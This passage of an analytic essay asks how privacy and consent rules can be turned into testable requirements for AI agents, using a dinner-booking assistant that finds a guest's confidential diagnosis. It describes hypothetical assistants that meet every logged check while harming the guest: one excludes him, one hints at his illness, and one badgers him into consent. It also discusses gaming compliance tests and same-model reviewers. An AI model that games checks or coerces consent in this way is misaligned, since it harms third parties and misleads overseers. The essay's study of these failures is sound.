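Authority is hard to track once agents delegate to other agents. Anthropic points out that a sub-agent receives the main agent's instruction where a user's request would normally be. A task that the main agent invented therefore looks fully authorised. Claude Code's checker reviews each task when the main agent delegates it, while the user's original request is still available to compare it with.

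Withdrawal of consent has to reach every agent in the same chain. Suppose Ana's assistant gives a booking agent access to her calendar, and the booking agent gives access to a payment agent. To save time, the software that controls each tool keeps a copy of the permission. When Ana withdraws permission, her assistant loses access immediately, but the payment agent keeps reading her calendar because its copy still works.

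*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) gives an example in which two receivers each pass withdrawals on to four such control points. If a withdrawal reaches only one receiver, the other four control points continue as before. The paper's question is what evidence would show that all eight enforced the withdrawal and prevented particular actions during a set period. A tester would need to see a prohibited action fail and a permitted one succeed through the same control point, because a failure alone could mean that the tool was out of order.

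An email that the payment agent queued at 13:59 may still go out at 14:01, after permission has been withdrawn. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) proposes a protocol that also covers actions that take effect while a withdrawal is still spreading. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) observes that an agent's journal can survive the record it was based on. If the booking agent wrote "Ana allows calendar access" and other agents share its notes, one of them could act on that sentence next month, even if Ana has since withdrawn permission.

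An agent may have permission from more than one source, so *VERA* (2026) requires a withdrawal to remove one link rather than cut off every agent in the chain. An agent stays active if another valid path still authorises it. Suppose Ana and her brother have each authorised the booking agent. If only one of them withdraws, the agent keeps running, but if both withdraw at once, it has to stop. A program that works out the two withdrawals separately and combines the results will wrongly leave the agent running, since neither withdrawal alone stops it.

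When one permission ends, an agent may keep using personal data only if a remaining permission covers the same data and purpose. The agent may keep running on the permission of Ana's brother, but that permission can't justify further access to her calendar.

Authority that expires unless someone renews it limits the damage from a lost withdrawal, as a short deadline does for copied data. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes a design in which a sub-agent can continue only while it receives regular proof that the agent above it is still active. If the proof must arrive every minute, a sub-agent that misses the withdrawal keeps its access for about a minute, provided the clocks and keys work as intended. Any appointments the payment agent has already copied into its notes still have to be deleted separately.

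## Whether the translation method works for AI data use

The method that produced 22 requirements for cookie banners has four steps: rank the sources, split each notion, state the violations and find a means of checking. None of them is specific to cookies. The argument for applying the method to AI systems that handle personal data has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Rules on data use have parts that concern events a system can log, such as opening a message or sending one.
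2. A developer can write those parts as requirements, each with a violation condition.
3. A developer can label every other part with whoever must judge it.
4. So the method yields a usable specification, even where it yields no full test.

A specification is usable if developers can build from it, testers can use it to catch some violations, and everyone can see who decides what it leaves open. The easiest way to test the premises is to apply them to a case.

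### A dinner for six

Ana's AI assistant can read her mail and calendar and send emails for her. She asks it to arrange a dinner for six with friends from her old job. While looking for dates, it opens an email from one of them, Ben. He writes that he has Crohn's disease, a chronic gut illness, and can't eat raw vegetables or spicy food at the moment. He adds that he doesn't want the others to know.

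Ranking the sources is already harder than it was for banners. The GDPR binds the company that runs the assistant, but it doesn't cover purely personal activity, so it would not stop Ana from telling the other four guests herself. Ben is relying on her friendship, which has no legal weight. Ranking by legal weight shows the company where it risks a fine, but it puts the norm Ben cares about most at the bottom.

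The developer also has to supply more of the norms. Santos, Bielova and Matte based eight of their 22 requirements on their own legal or technical analysis. They considered the list legally, though not technically, complete, but no one could claim to have listed all the norms of a dinner among friends.

Three requirements in the table are based on principles in Article 5 of the GDPR: purpose limitation, minimisation (use no more data than necessary) and storage limitation (keep data no longer than necessary). The assistant logs everything it opens, sends and stores.

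| Requirement | Source of the norm | Violation | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only mail and calendar | Ana's instruction | The assistant opens another app or account | Log |
| Write only to guests and restaurants | Ana's instruction | A message goes to any other address | Log |
| Read no more than the task needs | GDPR, minimisation | It opens messages with no bearing on the dinner | Log to list them, judgement to assess them |
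| Name the illness to nobody unless Ben agrees | Ben's request; GDPR rules on health data | A message names it without his earlier agreement | Log, one-sided |
| Give no clues to the illness | Ben's request | Readers of the messages can guess it | User study, one-sided |
| Tell the restaurant only what the kitchen needs | Custom | The booking gives a medical reason | Inspection |
| Use the diagnosis for this dinner only | GDPR, purpose limitation | A later task uses a note made from Ben's email | Log, one-sided |
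| Keep no health details afterwards | GDPR, storage limitation | A search of the notes finds one after the dinner | Log, one-sided |
| Ask Ana before an unclear disclosure | Agency law | It shares something a careful helper would have checked first | Judgement |

The log settles the requirements on apps and recipients, provided that it is complete, whereas software alone fully settled none of the banner requirements.

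A search for "Crohn's" finds messages that name the illness but misses indirect references such as "what Ben told you in March". To test for such clues, a researcher could show one group of readers the assistant's messages and another group messages from a run without Ben's email, then compare what the groups guess about him. Even if their guesses are similar, the messages may still reveal something to Ben's friends, who know more about him than strangers do.

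### Two designs that pass

Suppose one version of the assistant is built to be open about its reasons. When it rejects a restaurant, it tells the group whose needs ruled it out: "The curry house and the salad bar won't work for Ben." This message goes only to guests and names no illness, and the assistant keeps no notes. Every logged check passes, but four people now have a reason to ask Ben what is wrong. The user study might catch this, but if the readers can't guess the illness, the design passes that check too, even though Ben would still mind the message.

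Another version of the assistant tries to make the dinner easy to arrange. Ana didn't say which friends to invite, so it picks the five whose needs are simplest to meet. It leaves Ben out because of the illness he had confided to a friend. No message mentions him, and the assistant has told nobody about his illness. It also meets the purpose requirement, because it used the information only for this dinner.

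The nine requirements miss this because they mostly control what the assistant reads, keeps and tells people, and the assistant harmed Ben without telling anyone anything. A tenth requirement would cover the case by allowing the assistant to change the food, the place or the time because of a guest's health, but not the guest list.

A tester can't check this requirement from the log but can check it with an experiment. Suppose the tester runs the request 100 times with Ben's email in the mailbox and 100 times with a harmless email in its place. Ben is missing from the guest list 12 times, always in runs with the real email. If the email made no difference, the chance of all 12 omissions falling in those runs would be less than one in 5,000. This check is also one-sided, because 200 runs could miss a small bias.

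### How the premises hold up

The first premise holds for much of this case, because most of the requirements concern something the assistant opens, sends or keeps. But a log doesn't record why the assistant did something. It shows that the assistant opened Ben's email and later invited five other people, but not whether the email was the reason.

The log may also be spread across several systems. Jenkins and colleagues point out that one agent may combine a model, plugins and sub-agents from different suppliers, and that the records a supervisor needs may belong to another company. If a restaurant-search plugin stored "Ben, no raw vegetables", a search of the assistant's own notes would not find it.

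The second premise holds for the list of permitted recipients. It is less certain for the duty to ask Ana, because the violation condition relies on the phrase "a careful helper" and so mostly restates the rule. The phrase "fair choice" in the banner list had the same problem.

The third premise is the weakest, because a label can name someone who lacks the authority or information to judge. According to Jenkins and colleagues, effective human oversight requires the power to intervene, enough access to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures to follow. Ana has authority over her dinner but not over Ben's secret, and Ben, who does have that authority, doesn't know that the assistant exists.

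The label "nobody available" is still useful because it shows the developer where a cautious default is needed, which here is to say nothing. But by choosing that default, the developer makes a decision that someone else was supposed to make.

Strict requirements can also give the wrong result in cases nobody planned for. If Ben collapsed and Ana told the assistant to send his diagnosis to the ambulance service, the requirements would forbid it. The developer can add an exception for emergencies, but will not foresee every case that needs one.

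### Letting the model interpret the rules

Some researchers would skip most of the translation. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose designing AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when their users order them. They argue that frontier models can already read laws in ordinary language and reason about them with some reliability, whereas earlier legal scholars tended to assume that someone must first turn the law into code. A developer could then give the assistant the GDPR and Ben's email and leave out the table.

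*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys three ways of using law to guide AI systems: complying with the content of laws, using legal methods of interpretation, and borrowing legal structures. The duty to ask Ana is a structure borrowed from agency law, which governs people who act for others, such as employees, and sometimes requires them to ask for clarification.

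To illustrate interpretation, Kolt and colleagues imagine a user asking a system with the instruction "respect privacy" to unmask anonymous social media accounts. The system would consider similar past cases and the purpose of the instruction. The same method helps with Ben's email. The literal wording of "don't tell the others" allows the assistant to tell the restaurant everything, but the purpose of the instruction rules that out if one of the others works there.

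Kolt and colleagues accept that law is often indeterminate and contested. They reply that all rules in ordinary language have this problem, and that law at least has partial remedies, such as precedents, principles of interpretation and procedures for changing the rules. This is a good reply where courts have built up a body of decisions, but it is weaker for deciding what an assistant may tell dinner guests, because there are no precedents for that.

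They also describe the law as a minimum that AI systems should meet, but one that is not enough by itself. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), which assesses the proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues, notes that the proposal builds on ordinary agency law, under which agents must obey the law whatever their principals want. That duty may not help Ben much if Ana tells the assistant to announce his illness, because the GDPR would let her announce it herself.

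O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how an agent should decide what an unclear law requires. An agent that relied on its own judgement might reach radically unorthodox conclusions. One that predicted what a court would decide would still defer to a human authority, but it would have to exclude rulings won by means such as bribing the judge or hiding evidence. Many legal questions also never reach a court.

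No court will rule on this dinner, but the assistant could predict what Ben would say if he knew what it was about to do. Similarly, it must not count on his never finding out. Software that predicts people's privacy choices also needs a lot of data about them, as Kyi and colleagues point out, so the assistant would have to read more of Ben's emails to predict his wishes better.

Courts often ask what a reasonable person would have done, and models may be able to imitate that judgement. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, describe a study in which both people and language models, when judging negligence, gave more weight to how common a precaution is than to its cost and effectiveness. This finding could help define "a careful helper", but common practice is a poor standard for keeping secrets, because friends commonly pass on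 each other's news. The proceedings also record doubts about whether human behaviour is a high enough standard for AI.

*Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025) was more pessimistic. It tested models on a long citation manual for lawyers and warned that if they can't follow detailed but clear rules, they are a long way from following contested law. Models have improved a great deal since, and the inference was doubtful anyway, because trouble with intricate rules may not predict trouble with a simple but vague request like Ben's.

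### How far models agree on vague rules

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, measured how much models disagree about vague rules. They adapted 56 rules from the constitution of Anthropic's Claude, such as "demonstrate caution and conservative judgment". Five open models judged whether the replies in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations, and for two of those rules, in more than 85%.

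These figures sound worse than they are. Five judges who each answer "complies" 85% of the time, independently of one another, would fail to agree in 56% of cases. He and colleagues therefore also measured the entropy of the verdicts:

D = −Σ P(y) log P(y)

P(y) is the share of judges who give verdict y, and the sum runs over all verdicts. With logarithms to base 2, D is 0 when all five agree, 0.72 when one dissents, and 0.97 when they split three to two.

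They took the five rules with the highest average entropy and told all the models to use the same method of interpretation, such as reading a rule narrowly by its text or broadly by its purpose. Most of the 12 methods reduced disagreement, though for some rules only a few helped. Rewriting the rules more clearly also reduced disagreement.

Restricting the set of permitted methods can increase disagreement, contrary to what He and colleagues state. If 11 of 12 methods allow a message and one forbids it, a developer who permits only two of them may end up with an even split.

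The experiment is a reason to keep the table, although models can agree and still be wrong, and newer models might disagree less. Rewriting a vague rule until different readers apply it the same way is much the same work as finding a violation condition. The table also gives a tester something fixed to check the assistant against. If the only rule is "respect Ben's privacy", the assistant and the tester can read it differently without either being clearly wrong.

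### Third parties and open-ended tasks

Ben sent his email to Ana, and nobody asked him whether her AI assistant could read it. Pattison and colleagues would reply that the assistant is only exercising Ana's entitlement, not one of its own.

This is persuasive for opening one email, but less persuasive for things Ana could do and never would, such as searching ten years of mail for each guest's medical history. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) argues more generally that existing laws were not designed for systems with superhuman speed and scale, so AI agents can obey them and still cause harm. The limits on what the assistant may read and keep bring its behavior closer to what Ben could expect from Ana, who would forget most of the details.

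People can sometimes agree among themselves on how to use shared data. Kyi and colleagues cite a study in which participants negotiated their privacy preferences and reached agreement in 97.5% of scenarios, in just over three minutes. Friends could negotiate who may post a group photo, but they couldn't negotiate what to do about Ben's diagnosis without revealing it.

A general-purpose assistant also has no fixed purpose to tie consent to, but each request can supply one. Before it starts, the assistant could write down the purpose, the recipients, the people whose data it expects to use, and a deadline for deleting its notes. For the dinner, the purpose would be a booking for six, and the recipients would be the guests and one restaurant. The assistant would expect to use data about the guests and would have to delete its notes by the morning after. Software can then restrict sharing to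 those recipients and enforce the deadline.

This works badly for a request like "help me stay in touch with my friends", which covers every friend and never ends. As a purpose, it is about as vague as "to improve our services". The assistant could divide the request into smaller tasks and write a new form for each, but Ana would have to approve many forms and would probably stop reading them.

### Designing to the checks

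Companies that know the checks can design to pass them. For example, an opt-out box that starts empty passes the test for pre-ticked boxes. Kolt and colleagues expect a similar problem with AI, citing Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Developers who optimise for a test of legal compliance may unintentionally produce systems that break the law in ways the test can't detect.

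The assistant could meet the requirement for Ben's agreement by messaging him every hour to say that it can't book Ana's dinner until he lets it share his medical details with the restaurant. If he gave in by the evening, the log would show a clear act of agreement, for a stated purpose, before any disclosure. But in the terms of consent law, his agreement was not freely given, and the restaurant never needed the diagnosis.

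Kolt and colleagues recommend adding tests in which people deliberately look for failures that the standard test misses. Publishing the violation conditions but keeping the test cases secret would also help. A developer would know that the assistant must not give clues to an illness, but not which illness the tester will put in the mailbox or how the email will describe it. The tester would need new cases regularly, because old ones can leak into training data.

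Some gaming would remain, just as human lawyers routinely look for loopholes for their clients. A company that games a one-sided check must at least have stopped committing the violation that the check detects. The danger is that the company then presents the pass as proof of compliance.

### The model as its own judge

Several of the requirements need a judgement about meaning, and a company with millions of users will probably use a language model to make it. If the same model runs the assistant, it may repeat the assistant's mistakes when it reviews the output. Suppose the assistant reveals too much in 10% of difficult cases. A reviewer that misses one in ten of these errors, whatever their cause, would reduce the rate to 1%. A reviewer that interprets Ben's request the same way the assistant did would miss nearly all of them, leaving the rate close to 10%.

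Using a different model as the reviewer helps only to the extent that its errors differ from those of the first model. All five models that He and colleagues tested tended towards broad interpretations, so a unanimous verdict may reflect that shared tendency. Disagreement is more informative because it identifies cases for a person to review.

Courts have the same difficulty, since judges interpret the rules that limit their own power. Legal systems address this with appeals and published reasons, and He and colleagues note that the process for training a model on written principles has no comparable safeguard. O'Keefe and colleagues want a way to tell whether an agent is following a reasonable interpretation in good faith or rationalising what it wants to do.

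A company could copy part of the legal remedy by having people review a random sample of the model's verdicts, including those where no model objected. The reviewers should see Ben's email and the assistant's messages before they see its reasons, so a fluent explanation doesn't persuade them first.

### Whether consent is the right ideal

A deeper objection is that consent is a poor model to copy, because people can't foresee what will happen to their data. Solove (2024) argues in *Murky Consent* that most consent to data use is a fiction. He has studied privacy for more than 25 years and still doesn't know enough to decide confidently whether to use a smart doorbell. He deals with thousands of organisations, and to judge the risk from one of them he would have to question its engineers, read its contracts and examine its algorithms.

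Solove thinks that stricter consent rules can make things worse, because a documented "yes" may encourage companies to do more with the data. But he doesn't want to abolish consent, since the government would then have to decide nearly every use of data and people would lose the freedom to make their own choices, including bad ones. He proposes treating most consent as "murky", a weak and limited licence that comes with four duties:

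- The company must obtain consent appropriately, with stronger methods where the risk is higher.
- It must not thwart people's reasonable expectations.
- It must put their interests before its own.
- It must not create an unreasonable risk of harm to them or to society.

Ana's permission fits this description well, because she could not have known when she connected the assistant to her mail that it would find Ben's diagnosis. It therefore makes sense to treat her click as weak permission. The duty to respect reasonable expectations might also protect Ben, who never clicked anything. The duty of loyalty helps less, because it concerns a conflict between the company and the person who consents, and the conflict here is between Ana and Ben. The workshop proceedings mention the idea of giving AI systems duties to a wider group of people, but a system would then have to balance those duties against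 one another.

Solove's duties would be harder to check than the rules on consent. "Appropriately", "reasonable" and "unreasonable" all have open texture, so checking compliance with a specification based on them would rely more on judgement and less on the log. In an invited response to Solove, Elvy (2024) instead looks for ways to make consent more meaningful.

The objection weakens the case for consent more than the case for the translation method. Only two of the nine requirements in the table involve getting anyone's agreement. The other seven limit what the assistant may do regardless of what Ana or Ben agrees to, and a developer can derive similar limits from Solove's duties using the same four steps. For example, the duty "do not create an unreasonable risk" could lead to a ban on storing diagnoses in notes that other agents can read.

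Kyi and colleagues also think that individual consent fails, but they would leave the decision to consent assemblies, modelled on citizens' assemblies such as Ireland's on abortion and same-sex marriage. They suggest using these assemblies where asking each person is impractical, such as in smart homes that record visitors. Their paper proposes a design for the assemblies but does not test it.

An assembly could provide some of the missing judges. Its members would have a better claim than the company to decide what assistants in general may tell a restaurant about a guest, or what a careful helper would check first. But the assembly would not know Ben, who has asked Ana not to mention his gut illness to friends, though most members might see nothing wrong with doing so. Its decision should therefore set a minimum level of protection, which the assistant can raise for anyone who has asked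 for more.
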